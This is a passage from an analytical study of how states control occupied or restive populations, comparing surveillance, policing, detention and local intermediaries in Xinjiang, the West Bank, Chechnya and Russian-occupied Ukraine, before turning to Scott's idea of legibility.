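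In the deterrence model, a system like this raises *p*, the chance of catching a resister, but it also greatly raises *q*, the chance of punishing someone harmless. Kalyvas would expect the victims to turn to a rival who could protect them, but in Xinjiang there was no such rival. The model also leaves out a direct effect of internment, which is that people in camps cannot join a revolt even if the threat of punishment would not have deterred them.

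The Intercept's *Millions of Leaked Police Files Detail Suffocating Surveillance of China’s Uyghur Minority* draws on police records from Ürümqi, mostly from 2017 to 2019. In one case, the platform ordered police to investigate a chat group that offered free travel, because many members were relatives of prisoners. The police picked up one Uyghur man, who had never heard of the group, and wrote that they did not suspect him of anything. They still confiscated his phone and assigned an official to visit his household regularly, apparently because his sister had taken part in online religious discussions five months earlier. A couple who had joined those discussions were sent to a camp.

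Police searched people constantly and mostly found nothing. In Qidaowan, a precinct of about 30,000 people, officers searched 2,057 phones and scanned 935 faces in one week of April 2018 and recorded no suspects. At that rate, the number of phone searches would equal the precinct's population in about 15 weeks. People complained of three checks in one night, and some went back to older phones. The authorities also had to weed out worthless tips that police and informants had submitted to raise their numbers.

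The system was better at changing ordinary behaviour. At one mosque, visits over four months fell by 80,000, or more than 96 percent, from the year before. The mosque had closed for a time and lost its imam, but police also attributed the decline to detentions and fear in their report. In some records, police describe lower attendance as a success.

### The people behind the cameras

Adrian Zenz and James Leibold, who study China's policies towards ethnic minorities, used official job advertisements to estimate how many people the system required. *Chen Quanguo*, their September 2017 article in China Brief, reports that Xinjiang advertised 90,866 security posts between August 2016 and July 2017. About 95 percent were for assistant police, who have little training and no power of arrest. They were to staff an estimated 7,500 "convenience" police stations, which offer first aid and phone charging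 but exist mainly to watch the neighbourhood. Central Kashgar and Ürümqi had one every 300 to 500 metres.

*Xinjiang's Rapidly Evolving Security State* (Zenz and Leibold 2017) also gives a figure of nearly 90,000, but for officers recruited since the 2009 riots. Zenz's 2018 testimony, which draws on a later draft by both authors, raises the count for Chen's first year to 100,680 posts. Not all advertised posts were filled. In the samples of assistant police intakes with known results, the authorities filled about 70 percent of places. At that rate, 90,866 posts would yield roughly 64,000 recruits.

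The same draft estimates that Xinjiang had 478 police per 100,000 people in 2017, compared with 212 in China as a whole. The national figure looks slightly too high, since the draft's total of 2.625 million officers works out at about 190 per 100,000. Xinjiang therefore had between 2.3 and 2.5 times the national number of police per person.

*Policing East Turkistan* (Carrdus, 2023) points out that these figures exclude the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force, and the separate police of the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a huge state enterprise with its own militia. They also exclude civilian officials who do police work. According to Human Rights Watch, the government has sent 200,000 officials from public agencies and state companies to visit and watch residents since 2014, with some teams based in villages. From October 2016, many officials also had to stay regularly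 in Muslim families' homes, and there is no sign that the families could refuse.

| Personnel | Number | Per 1,000 inhabitants |
|---|---|---|
| Police and assistant police, 2017 | 113,000 | 4.8 |
| People's Armed Police | 70,000–200,000 | 3.0–8.5 |
| Officials sent to visit residents since 2014 | 200,000 | 8.5 |
| Total | 383,000–513,000 | 16–22 |

The total is rough. The lower figure for the armed police comes from a 2013 press report, and the higher one, which Carrdus finds plausible, comes from anecdotal accounts. The visiting officials may not all have served at the same time, and Quinlivan would not have counted them as security forces. Even so, the range includes his ratio of 20 per 1,000, which he proposed before smartphones. China still used a large force alongside its cameras. By 2016, Ürümqi had more than 160,000 cameras and 1,000 people to monitor them day and night, or more than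 160 cameras per person even if all 1,000 were on duty at once.

Many of the new police were Uyghurs. They made up 83 percent of recruits in three intakes in Kashgar prefecture, though these intakes may not be typical. The work paid about 4,700 yuan a month, roughly one and a half times the average wage in small private businesses, and did not require a degree. Some Uyghurs also joined because they thought a uniform would protect them, or to get out of villages they could not otherwise leave. Several of Zenz's sources reported that officers who tried to resign risked being sent to a camp themselves.

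A Uyghur assistant policeman has almost nothing to bargain with, unlike the princes of British India, who had armies and revenues. The state hires him individually, can detain him for disloyalty, and uses the same app to score officials on how well they carry out its orders. It uses his language and local knowledge without giving him any power of his own. This largely solves the principal-agent problem that Marcum describes, although the padded tips in Ürümqi suggest that officers still exaggerated how much work they were doing.

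### Detention and the fall in violence

The usual estimate is that the authorities detained about one million people, or a tenth of the region's ethnic minorities, in camps, pre-trial detention centres and prisons. An article in China Leadership Monitor calls this plausible. Carrdus gives 1.8 million for the whole period since 2016. The Financial Times' *How China is breaking apart a people and its culture* (2026) reports more than 578,000 prosecutions between 2017 and 2022. The detention and prosecution figures overlap because the authorities later gave many camp inmates formal prison sentences.

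Zenz and Leibold (2019), in *Securitizing Xinjiang*, found that the number of known attacks had fallen. The last major one they found was a stabbing at a coal mine in September 2015 that left 50 people dead, though smaller knife attacks continued into 2017. The government restricts reporting from the region, but Zenz and Leibold thought it unlikely that a large attack would go completely unnoticed.

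It is hard to credit the new system with all of the fall in violence, because the fall began before Chen arrived. The coal-mine attack came eleven months before his arrival, and his predecessor was already claiming a substantial decline in violence in March 2015. Police numbers and surveillance had been growing since 2009, so earlier measures may have helped. Chen's police stations and the platform may have kept violence from returning.

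Cameras were only one of many changes. Mass internment removed a large part of the population that the government distrusted. From 2016 residents had to hand in their passports, and Human Rights Watch (2025) reports that most Uyghurs still cannot leave. The travel restrictions also made it hard for would-be rebels to find refuge abroad. Officials sent Uyghurs back to their home districts, limited sales of sugar, which can be used to make bombs, and made restaurants chain up their knives.

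Decades of settlement by Han Chinese, the country's majority, had also given Xinjiang a large population with little reason to shelter Uyghur rebels. Chen's measures may have worked against this settlement. Han residents told Zenz and Leibold that the checks made them want to leave too. Economists have tried to isolate the effect of surveillance elsewhere in China, but too much changed at once in Xinjiang for anyone to do so there.

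### The United Nations and the Chinese government

In August 2022 the United Nations human rights office found China responsible for "serious human rights violations" in Xinjiang, as Amnesty International's *China* (2025) recounts. The office concluded that the violations might amount to crimes against humanity.

The Chinese government dismissed the report. It says that it has been fighting terrorism, separatism and religious extremism, that the camps were vocational training centres, and that its police systems target terrorists "with precision". A 2019 government white paper said the authorities had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in Xinjiang since 2014. The attacks of those years were real, and a government would have had to respond to them. But in a single week of June 2017, officials in four prefectures sent more people to camps than the white paper's total, so by the government's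 own figures the system reached far beyond terrorists.

Foreign pressure has had little visible effect on the policy. The United States, the European Union, Britain and Canada sanctioned Chinese officials in 2021, and an American law from the same year bars goods made in Xinjiang unless importers can show they were made without forced labour. Indonesia, Pakistan and other governments shielded China at the United Nations. Human Rights Watch (2026) says the international response "fizzled". Xi visited Xinjiang in September 2025 and called the party's system of ethnic autonomy "entirely correct" (Li, 2025, *Xi celebrates in Xinjiang amid surveillance and repression*).

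### What has replaced the checkpoints

Much of the visible police state has gone. Taipei Times (2021) reported that by October 2021 armoured vehicles no longer patrolled Kashgar, the sirens had stopped, and many of the street cameras were gone. ABC News' *After years of brutal repression, China's Communist Party tries to turn Xinjiang* reported later that facial-recognition cameras had replaced the police checkpoints. State media now promote the region to tourists. In Xinhua's *Influx of intl tourists helps illuminate the real Xinjiang* (2025), a German visitor praises the trains and the scenery.

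A writer for Fair Observer saw no checkpoints or patrols on his first day back in Kashgar, where both had been common in 2016, and concluded that accounts of security checks were outdated or grossly inflated. Those accounts may well have been outdated by then, but digital surveillance is harder for a visitor to see than checkpoints. Darren Byler, an anthropologist who studies the system, told Li in 2025 that cameras still recognise faces and licence plates and that the authorities track what people do online. Kondi (2026), in *Monitoring the Frontier*, used government purchasing records to show that police bureaus in Xinjiang and three other regions are buying biometric equipment that uses AI. They buy it mostly through Chinese distributors, which limits the effect of foreign sanctions.

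Some camps appear to have closed, but Human Rights Watch reported in August 2026 that hundreds of thousands of Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims were still in prison. The Uyghur Human Rights Project's *UHRP Analysis Finds 1 in 26 Uyghurs Imprisoned* estimates that Xinjiang's non-Han peoples are imprisoned at a rate of 3,814 per 100,000, about three and a half times the rate in El Salvador, which has the highest known national rate.

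These changes could mean that a state needs a huge staff to establish control but fewer people to maintain it, with machines doing more of the surveillance. They could also mean that people who remember 2017 behave carefully whether or not anyone is watching, while many of those who might have organised resistance are in prison. Both are probably partly true. Researchers have almost no access to the region, and they cannot tell from the disappearance of street patrols how many police have left the force.

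The government also had economic reasons to remove the checkpoints. The checkpoints had nearly doubled travel times, whereas cameras do less damage to business because they let people and goods keep moving. Shops also had to pay for guards, alarms and scanners. Private investment in fixed assets fell by 22 percent in 2016, or nearly 100 billion yuan, though security may not have been the only cause. By comparison, wages for 64,000 recruits at 4,700 yuan a month would total about 3.6 billion yuan a year.

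### Why China could afford it

Of the cases so far, Xinjiang best supports the coercion theorists. Outsiders cannot measure how many Uyghurs accept Chinese rule, but the government's refusal to return most people's passports suggests it does not trust their loyalty. It has still obtained outward compliance in very private matters, and no organised resistance is visible. Uyghurs have little of the leverage that Sharp's theory requires, because the state can bring in other workers and police and has put many Uyghurs to work under threat of detention.

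Few foreign occupiers could copy this system. Xinjiang borders the rest of China, so reinforcements can arrive by road and rail, and no neighbouring state shelters a rebel army. Nobody expects the Chinese government to leave, so a Uyghur policeman has no other government to prepare for, unlike an Afghan officer in 2021, who had good reason to think the Taliban would soon be in charge. China has also been willing to accept years of sanctions and condemnation.

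China could pay for the surveillance and policing staff because Xinjiang is small compared with the rest of the country. The region has about 1.5 percent of China's population and produces a similar share of its economic output. China has more than 100 people for every Uyghur, while the United States in 2003 had about 12 for every Iraqi, and few Americans spoke Arabic.

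## Systems of control in the West Bank, Chechnya and Russian-occupied Ukraine

Israel uses some of the tools in the West Bank that China uses in Xinjiang, but with fewer staff and against people who resist more openly. Russia ended a rebellion in Chechnya with little advanced technology, and since 2022 it has imposed its rule on parts of Ukraine while fighting a war there.

### Permits, checkpoints and face recognition in the West Bank

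Israel captured the West Bank from Jordan in 1967. More than three million Palestinians and roughly half a million Israeli settlers live there. Since the 1990s the Palestinian Authority, a self-governing body with its own police, has run the main cities. The Israeli army controls most of the land between them and enters the cities when it chooses.

Palestinians need Israeli permits to work in Israel, to build in much of the West Bank, and to reach the specialist hospitals in East Jerusalem. Patients made 93,051 permit applications between January and October 2026, and Israel approved 76 percent, according to *Humanitarian Situation Report, 5 November 2026* (2026) from OCHA, the United Nations' humanitarian office. The remaining applications, more than 22,000, were refused or had received no answer by the day of the appointment.

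Checkpoints and road closures enforce the permit rules. OCHA's *Movement and Access* (2026) counted 925 obstacles to movement in December 2025, 43 percent more than the average for the previous twenty years. Soldiers staffed only 89 of them around the clock. OCHA's *Movement and Access in the West Bank* (2026) recorded another 384 that were gates or had gates. A few soldiers can lock a gate and leave. *The Cost of Closure* (2026) measured waits of 15 to 50 minutes at 14 checkpoints and estimated that Palestinians lose about $764,600 in working time a day.

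Soldiers also use a group of databases and apps with "Wolf" in their names. Amnesty International's *Automated Apartheid* (2023) describes them from visits to the city of Hebron and from testimony that soldiers gave to Breaking the Silence, an organisation of Israeli veterans:

- *Wolf Pack* is a database of West Bank Palestinians, with their photographs, relatives, permits and number plates, and whether Israel wants to arrest them. Soldiers used to telephone an operations room to consult it, and often held people for a long time while they waited for an answer.
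- *Blue Wolf* is a phone app that gives soldiers this information on the spot. They photograph a person, and the app tells them whether to arrest, detain or release him.
- *Red Wolf* works at checkpoints in Hebron. Cameras photograph each person who enters, and the soldier's screen shows whether that person may pass. If the system does not know a face, the soldier can match it to an identity card, and the system recognises it next time.

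The Israeli army has not officially confirmed that it uses face recognition, though it made a training video about Blue Wolf. The three systems display similar information, so Amnesty infers that they are probably connected.

Officers rewarded soldiers for the number of faces they photographed. One sergeant who served in Hebron in 2020 told Breaking the Silence that his patrols went out with orders to bring back ten. Another soldier recalled an officer asking for at least twenty, and said soldiers didn't need to see anything suspicious before taking a photograph. The sergeant said he had never heard of anyone refusing, because "they can't say no". He found the photographs most useful before an arrest, when soldiers needed to know what the wanted man looked like.

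Face recognition solves only part of Kalyvas's identification problem. Soldiers can use it to check who someone is, but not to find out who planted a bomb, for which Israel relies on intercepted calls and informants.

### Intercepted calls, informants and Palestinian police

Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, used to store the calls of tens of thousands of suspects, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Cloud Used by Israel's Unit 8200 for Palestinian Surveillance*. Davies and Abraham (2025) reported in *Microsoft Azure allegedly enables indiscriminate mass surveillance of the Palestinian population* that in late 2021 the unit's commander won support from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, for a separate area of the company's Azure cloud. The unit then began storing millions of calls a day from the West Bank and Gaza, usually for about a month. This let officers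 listen to calls a person had made before coming under suspicion. Arab News' *Israel’s Unit 8200 used Microsoft cloud* (2025) adds that the army reportedly used the recordings to blackmail and detain people, and to justify killings afterwards.

In May, Microsoft (2025) said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but admitted that it could not see what customers did on their own servers. After the press reports in August, it hired a law firm to investigate. On 25 September it disabled some of the military's storage and AI services, according to Human Rights Watch's *Palestine* (2025). *Israel/OPT* (Davies and Abraham, 2025) reported that Microsoft told Israeli officials Unit 8200 had broken its terms of service. Amnesty International pointed out that Microsoft still supplied other products to Israel's defence ministry. The Guardian reported that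 the unit had moved the recordings elsewhere within days of the first article. A foreign supplier can therefore interrupt such a system, but perhaps only briefly if the army can find another supplier.

The Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service, uses permits and intercepted calls to recruit Palestinian informants. A man may cooperate because he needs a permit for work or for his child's treatment, or because he fears exposure of an affair or a debt revealed in his calls. In 2014, 43 reservists from Unit 8200 refused further service in the occupied territories, partly in protest at the use of private information to recruit collaborators. Surveillance has therefore helped Israel find local intermediaries as well as reducing its need for them.

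The Palestinian Authority has about 30,000 police, who keep public order in the cities and arrest some militants. The Authority's leaders have their own reasons to do this, since their rival Hamas drove them out of Gaza in 2007, but many Palestinians regard it as work for the occupier. Israel does not fully trust the police either. In December 2024 the Authority sent about 300 men against armed groups in the Jenin refugee camp. Israeli officers praised the operation but thought it too slow, and they limited the weapons the police could receive in case some of them changed sides, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF managing Second Intifada-levels of West Bank terror better despite fewer soldiers*. A few weeks later the Israeli army launched its own operation, forced the Authority's men to withdraw and quickly took three camps in Jenin and Tulkarm, according to ACLED's *Iron Wall or iron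 fist*. Israel also collects customs duties for the Authority and has repeatedly withheld the money, so the police have often gone without full pay.

### Troops and violence in the West Bank

Israel had about 11 battalions in the West Bank before 2022, up to 30 at the peak between 2022 and 2024, and 19 in December 2024. The Jerusalem Post (2026) reported that it had 26 in July 2026. The army does not disclose the number of soldiers. If a battalion has about 500, 26 battalions come to 13,000 soldiers, or just under four for every 1,000 Palestinians. Adding the Palestinian Authority's police raises the ratio to about 13 per 1,000. This excludes Israel's Border Police and the settlers' defence squads. Israel can also send reinforcements within hours because the territory is next door.

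The table gives the army's figures for violence, as reported by The Jerusalem Post and, for 2024 and 2025, by Fabian in *IDF* (The Times of Israel). The Palestinian attacks include shootings, stabbings and car-rammings, but not stone-throwing.

| Year | Palestinian attacks | Israelis killed | Palestinians killed by the army | Settler attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 48 | 2–5 | 27 | 339 |
| 2020 | 50 | 2–5 | 20 | 353 |
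| 2021 | 91 | 2–5 | 77 | 446 |
| 2022 | 342 | 32 | 155 | 947 |
| 2023 | 847 | 41 | 504 | 1,045 |
| 2024 | 258 | 35 | 500 | 682 |
| 2025 | 57 | 20 | 240 | 867 |

Israeli soldiers were already using Blue Wolf, a face-recognition app, in 2020, and Palestinian attacks then rose seventeenfold in three years. Attacks fell by 93 percent between 2023 and 2025, after the army nearly tripled its battalions, resumed air strikes and began to keep troops in the northern refugee camps. By late 2024 it was holding 3,700 Palestinians in administrative detention, which requires no trial, compared with about 1,000 during the Second Intifada, the Palestinian uprising that began in 2000. The timing suggests that soldiers and arrests did more than cameras to reduce the attacks. However, the army used face recognition most heavily in Hebron, while much of the violence was in Jenin and other northern cities, so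 the earlier rise in attacks does not show that the technology failed where the army installed it.

The Israeli government argues that these measures save lives. Attacks from the West Bank killed about 40 Israelis in 2024, down from about 450 in a comparable period of the Second Intifada. The Shin Bet reported that security forces had prevented more than a thousand incidents in 2025, a figure outsiders cannot check. After hearing this figure, the army's chief of staff froze a planned cut in troops (Ynet's *IDF chief freezes plan to scale back forces in West Bank*). Illegal crossings into Israel fell from about 40,000 a week before 2022 to between 800 and 1,500. The army attributes most of that fall to six extra battalions along the boundary.

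Amnesty replies that security cannot justify restrictions on this scale. The databases hold records only on Palestinians, and settlers in Hebron use other roads and do not have to pass the same checkpoints. Amnesty calls the system apartheid, a charge Israel rejects. In a 2024 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice found the occupation itself unlawful. One resident showed Amnesty's researchers the farthest point he dared walk to from the house where he was born, a few metres short of the bus stop. The system evidently makes Palestinians obey restrictions on their movement, but it has not made them accept Israeli rule.

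The government has also given up one of its means of influence. Before October 2023, about 140,000 West Bank Palestinians had permits to work in Israel or the settlements, but by the end of 2025 about 26,000 did. Unemployment rose from around 12 percent to 30 percent. The army favours issuing more permits for work in the settlements because it thinks they relieve pressure. Workers who could lose a permit also have more reason to stay out of trouble. But attacks fell during the two years when most workers had no permits, so the deterrent effect of permits may be small, or the other measures may have outweighed its loss.

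Control can fail even when the authorities can identify offenders, as settler violence shows. Israeli officials believe that about 300 extremists, most of them living in 42 illegal outposts, are behind the violent attacks, and that 70 of these commit the worst ones. The authorities know who many of them are but rarely prosecute them, and officers complained to Fabian that courts often fail to back their restraining orders. In September 2026 more than 100 settlers stopped soldiers from escorting a Palestinian family home under a court order, according to OCHA's *Humanitarian Situation Report, 2 October 2026* (2026). In December the army demolished six outposts. A villager quoted in Sawafta and Magid's *Settlers return to West Bank outposts after Israeli raid* (2026) saw settlers put their tents back half an hour after the troops left. Israel released all 13 settlers it had arrested.

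Late in 2026 the army was still stretched. On 23 October two Palestinians shot dead two soldiers in Hebron, the city with the Wolf cameras. The army responded with a ten-day operation in which about 3,000 people reportedly had to leave their homes. In November a senior officer warned that settler violence was wearing down combat troops and taking time from counterterrorism (i24NEWS's *IDF warns Jewish nationalist violence in West Bank is undermining counterterrorism operations* (2026)). That month the army also withdrew a division after six weeks because it had to be ready for war in Lebanon. The emergencies the division had prepared for included Palestinian police turning their weapons on Israelis, according to The Jerusalem Post's *West Bank settler violence surges as IDF faces criticism over deployments*.

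### The Gaza barrier on 7 October 2023

Israel relied more heavily on sensors around Gaza. It withdrew its soldiers and settlers from the territory in 2005, and Hamas took power there two years later. In December 2021 Israel completed a 65-kilometre barrier with radar, cameras, remotely operated machine guns and an underground wall against tunnels. The barrier cost about 3.5 billion shekels, or $1.1 billion. It allowed a few hundred soldiers to guard the whole border, and many of them did so by watching screens.

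On the morning of 7 October 2023, Hamas used small drones to bomb cameras, gun posts and communication towers, and its snipers shot out other cameras. Soldiers in the control rooms could then see little of the border, and fighters broke through the fence with explosives and bulldozers. The Israeli army's investigation, published in February 2025, found that more than 5,000 attackers crossed and that 767 soldiers were on the border that morning. The attackers killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. Soldiers took many hours to reach some of the villages.

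The sensors failed partly because the attackers could disable many of them at once with the same cheap weapons. Too few soldiers were close enough to respond, and the army had moved two companies of commandos from the Gaza border to the West Bank just days earlier. The barrier had often stopped small groups, but it only briefly delayed a large, well-planned assault.

Israeli intelligence failed as well as the sensors. More than a year earlier, officers had obtained a Hamas plan for a similar attack and judged that Hamas could not carry it out. Soldiers who watched the border cameras had also reported fighters rehearsing, but commanders misread the warnings. Their confidence in the barrier may have contributed to that mistake, and it certainly made the mistake more damaging, because no strong force was waiting behind the fence.

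The barrier was meant only to stop Hamas from crossing the border. Israel was not trying to govern daily life in Gaza, so the barrier's failure is weak evidence on whether cameras can make a population obey. It does show that it is dangerous to use sensors to justify a smaller garrison when the enemy has a protected place to prepare. After the attack, Israel sent thousands of reservists to guard settlements in the West Bank, which suggests that it drew the same conclusion.

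### Chechnya under the Kadyrovs

Russia lost a war against Chechnya's separatists between 1994 and 1996, then invaded again in 1999 with more than 80,000 troops. The republic had about a million people, so Russia had some 80 soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants, four times the ratio in Quinlivan's rule. Russian forces destroyed much of the capital, Grozny, and captured it in early 2000, but ambushes and bombings went on for years.

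Moscow then left more and more of the fighting to Chechens. Akhmat Kadyrov, the republic's chief Muslim cleric, had supported holy war against Russia in the 1990s, but he fell out with the Islamists among the rebels and changed sides. President Vladimir Putin put him in charge of Chechnya's administration in 2000. After a bomb killed Kadyrov in 2004, power passed to his son Ramzan, who commanded the family's militia and became president of the republic in 2007, aged 30. Russia formally ended its counterterrorist operation in 2009.

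The Kadyrovs offered amnesty to rebels who surrendered and took many of them into their militia and the police. These men knew which rebels were still fighting, where they hid and who fed them. Lyall attributes the success of Chechen sweeps to this kind of local knowledge. For rebels on the losing side, a police salary and protection from the Russian army were also better than continuing to fight from the forest.

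The militia pressured rebels by detaining their relatives and burning down their families' houses, often to force a fighter to surrender. When gunmen killed 14 policemen in Grozny in December 2014, Ramzan Kadyrov announced that the families of militants would lose their homes and have to leave Chechnya, and masked men burned several houses. In the deterrence model, such punishment discourages resistance because a rebel who does not fear death may still fear for his family. It also punished innocent people, but by then the rebels were too weak to protect them.

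Moscow paid for the system, usually supplying about four-fifths of Chechnya's budget. The money rebuilt Grozny and funded the salaries and contracts that Kadyrov distributed. In 2022 he put the federal contribution at about 300 billion roubles a year and admitted that the republic could not survive for long without it. That is roughly 200,000 roubles for each of Chechnya's 1.5 million people.

Technology was not decisive in Chechnya. Kadyrov's men monitor social media and use cameras, but they had largely defeated the insurgency by about 2010, before face recognition was in common use. It helped that Russian forces had killed the main separatist leaders by 2006, that much of the population was exhausted, and that some of the fighting had moved to neighbouring republics. Even so, Moscow could not have withdrawn most of its extra troops without Chechens to take over their work.

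In return, Putin let Kadyrov run Chechnya largely as he liked. Kadyrov's forces have tortured critics and gay men with almost no risk of prosecution. In 2015 he told them to open fire on police from other Russian regions who operated in Chechnya without his knowledge. That year an officer from a Chechen unit shot dead the opposition politician Boris Nemtsov near the Kremlin, and investigators never managed to question one of the officer's commanders, whom Nemtsov's family suspected of organising the murder. Moscow gets public loyalty and soldiers for its war in Ukraine. But it funds an armed force that obeys Kadyrov first, and it has given up much of its own authority in the republic to keep the peace.

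The arrangement also depends on Kadyrov's health. Putin supported him for another term in 2026, although Kadyrov said he was running only because he had to (Кильдиярова's *"Вынужденно" у власти. Почему Кремль снова делает ставку на Кадырова*). He officially won 99.85 percent of the vote and took office again on 5 October (Коммерсантъ's *Рамзан Кадыров вступил в должность главы Чечни на новый срок* (2026)). The election had no independent observers, and human rights groups have recorded forced turnout for years, according to Кильдиярова's *Ритуал для Кремля. Как Чечня готовится к переизбранию Кадырова*. The result therefore shows that he can get people to the polls, but almost nothing about what they think of him. Analysts cited in Caucasian Knot's *The appearance of competition has become a way to legitimize Kadyrov's stay* believe he holds these elections to avoid depending on other powerful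 Chechens.

The Institute for Security and Development Policy's *The Chechen Choice* (2026) describes frequent reports that Ramzan Kadyrov's health is getting worse, and predicts that Moscow will want a smooth succession. If he dies, his relatives and commanders may compete for the money and the armed men, and Moscow will have to choose among people whose loyalty was to him.

### Russian-occupied Ukraine

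Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and sponsored separatist governments in parts of Donetsk and Luhansk. After its full invasion in 2022, it occupied more of those regions and much of Zaporizhzhia and Kherson, and that September it declared all four part of Russia. Nearly all other governments regard its presence as an occupation, but Edelstein's count would exclude it because Russia claims permanent sovereignty.

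Russian forces began by screening the population, a procedure they called filtration. At checkpoints and camps they took fingerprints and photographs, searched phones, questioned people about their relatives and politics, and made many men undress to look for tattoos or bruises from firing a rifle. They sent people who failed the screening to detention centres. Ukraine's human rights commissioner has estimated that Russia holds about 16,000 Ukrainian civilians. United Nations investigators have found that Russian authorities tortured detainees widely and systematically.

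The authorities then required residents to have a Russian passport to receive a pension, keep a public job, register property or get regular medical care. By March 2025 Russia reported that it had issued about 3.5 million passports in the four regions. That month Putin ordered Ukrainians without a Russian passport to legalise their status or leave by 10 September. Men who take a Russian passport also become liable to conscription and may have to fight against Ukraine. The number of passports issued measures compliance but is weak evidence that residents consider Russian rule legitimate, since a diabetic who needs insulin has to apply whatever his loyalties are.

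Russia also took over communications. In 2022 it rerouted internet traffic in Kherson through Russian networks, and residents lost Ukrainian mobile service and had to buy SIM cards from operators under Russian control. Soldiers stop people and search their phones, and a subscription to a Ukrainian news channel can lead to an arrest. In August 2025 Russia restricted calls on WhatsApp and Telegram, and from September it required sellers to install Max, a state-backed messaging app, on new phones. These measures make it harder for residents to organise, pass information to Ukraine, and learn how many others oppose the occupation.

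Russia had difficulty finding officials at first. In March 2022 Russian soldiers abducted Ivan Fedorov, the elected mayor of Melitopol, and installed a local councillor in his place. To run the Kherson and Zaporizhzhia regions, Russia appointed Volodymyr Saldo, a former mayor of Kherson, and Yevhen Balytskyi, a former member of Ukraine's parliament. Such men had some local experience but a much smaller following than the Kadyrovs, so Russia also brought in administrators, teachers and police from its own regions. The local officials depend heavily on the Russian army, because Ukraine would prosecute them as traitors if it returned. This makes them more obedient than Kadyrov but less able to win people over through family or religion.

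Ukraine's intelligence services and their local helpers have killed several of these intermediaries. A gunman killed Oleksii Kovalov, a Ukrainian member of parliament who had joined the occupation administration in Kherson, in August 2022. Car bombs killed Mikhail Filiponenko, a member of the Russian-installed parliament, in Luhansk in November 2023, and Serhii Yevsiukov, a former prison chief, in Donetsk in December 2024. An explosion killed Manolis Pilavov, a former mayor of Luhansk under the separatists, in July 2025. Saboteurs have also damaged railways and passed on the positions of Russian troops. The attacks make collaboration dangerous, but they have not stopped the administration from working. They are also a poor measure of public opinion, since a foreign-trained agent can plant a bomb without much local support.

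Events in Kherson city show more clearly how far fear can hide public opinion. Residents protested openly in March 2022, until soldiers dispersed the crowds and began to seize organisers, and the streets became quiet. When the Russians retreated that November, crowds came out to greet the Ukrainian army. Many people who had sided with Russia had already left across the river, so the crowds did not represent everyone who had lived under the occupation, but the earlier quiet had clearly not meant consent.

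Russia planned for permanent rule in the areas it still held. A law Putin signed in December 2025 lets the authorities in the four regions take over homes they consider ownerless, many of which belong to people who fled. A national strategy that took effect in January 2026 calls for measures to strengthen Russian identity there. Russia may in time govern a more obedient population than the one it conquered, because many opponents have gone and Russians are moving in. That would resemble the method Lipsitz and Kritzer described, in which a conqueror rules by replacing some of the inhabitants.

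The number of troops is hard to interpret. Putin said in 2025 that more than 700,000 Russian soldiers were in the war zone, or about 200 for every 1,000 people with new passports, but most of them were fighting the Ukrainian army. A British estimate from early 2024 put the national guard force that polices the occupied areas at 35,000, or about 10 per 1,000. This lower figure understates the force available to suppress unrest, because the guard can call on the army nearby.

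### Xinjiang and the three cases compared

The table sets these systems beside the one in Xinjiang. The force ratios are rough, and they count different kinds of personnel.

| | Xinjiang | West Bank | Chechnya | Occupied Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force per 1,000 inhabitants | 16–22, including visiting officials | About 4 Israeli soldiers and 9 Palestinian police | About 80 federal troops in 2000; far fewer later, with local forces in their place | About 10 national guards, with a large army nearby |
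| Local intermediaries | Uyghur police, hired one by one | Informants; Palestinian Authority police whom Israel distrusts | A ruling family with its own armed men | Appointed officials with small followings; staff from Russia |
| Technology | Police data platform, cameras, phone checks | Face recognition, intercepted calls, sensors | Secondary | Phone searches, control of networks, screening records |
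| Money | Heavy spending on police and surveillance | Permits and customs revenue, which Israel can withhold | Subsidies of about four-fifths of the budget | Pensions, salaries and services that require a passport |
| Violence | Mass detention; no known recent major attacks | Raids, detention and air strikes; attacks far below their 2023 peak | War, then torture and punishment of relatives; few attacks now | Detention and torture; sabotage and assassinations |
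| Consent | Unknown | Widespread open opposition | Unknown; official votes above 99% | Unknown and probably mixed; passports under pressure |

The table cannot settle how much technology matters, because the four cases differ in too many other ways. Chechnya became fairly quiet without much technology, while Israel still faces attacks despite having a great deal. But Chechnya had an armed family willing to change sides, and Israel faces a population with a national movement and support abroad. Xinjiang could suggest that technology matters more, but China combined its cameras with mass detention and a huge police force. In Ukraine, Russia is still at war with the state whose people it is trying to rule.

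The cases were also chosen because they are prominent examples of control, so they do not represent all attempts at it. In all four, the ruling power borders the territory and has given people little reason to expect it to leave, so none shows what the same equipment would do for a distant occupier. To isolate the effect of technology, researchers would have to compare similar places that received it at different times while policing and spending stayed much the same.

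## Whether better information solves the occupier's problem

An occupier that knew who was resisting could punish those people and leave everyone else alone. American forces in Vietnam and Iraq rarely knew who was resisting, which is one reason they bombed villages and arrested bystanders. States have tried for centuries to learn more about their subjects. Researchers have recently begun to measure how phones, cameras and face recognition affect revolt and repression.

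### Legibility

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott used *legibility* for how far a ruler can identify, count, locate and classify people and property. Early modern kings often could not tell who owned a field, and many of their subjects had no fixed surname. States therefore imposed surnames, standard measures, land registers and censuses. Legibility made states less dependent on local notables, because officials could tax and conscript people without asking a notable to identify them.

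These tools work by leaving things out. A land register can show who owns a field but not how the neighbours share its water in a dry year. Scott's best-known example is the scientific forestry that officials in Prussia and Saxony developed from the late eighteenth century. They wanted timber, so they replaced mixed woods with rows of Norway spruce, which were easy to count and cut. The first generation of trees grew well. Later ones often grew poorly, because the foresters had cleared away the undergrowth and dead wood that kept the soil fertile. Scott thinks planned villages and collective farms failed for a similar reason. Officials overrode practical local knowledge, which he calls *metis*, because it did not appear in their records.

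An occupier can remove people with much cruder information than it needs to govern them. Scott reproduces a map that Amsterdam's statistics office made in 1941, under German occupation, on which each dot stood for ten Jews. The Germans could deport the people who lived in those neighbourhoods without understanding how the neighbourhoods worked, because they needed names and addresses, which the Dutch population registers supplied.

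### American attempts in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan

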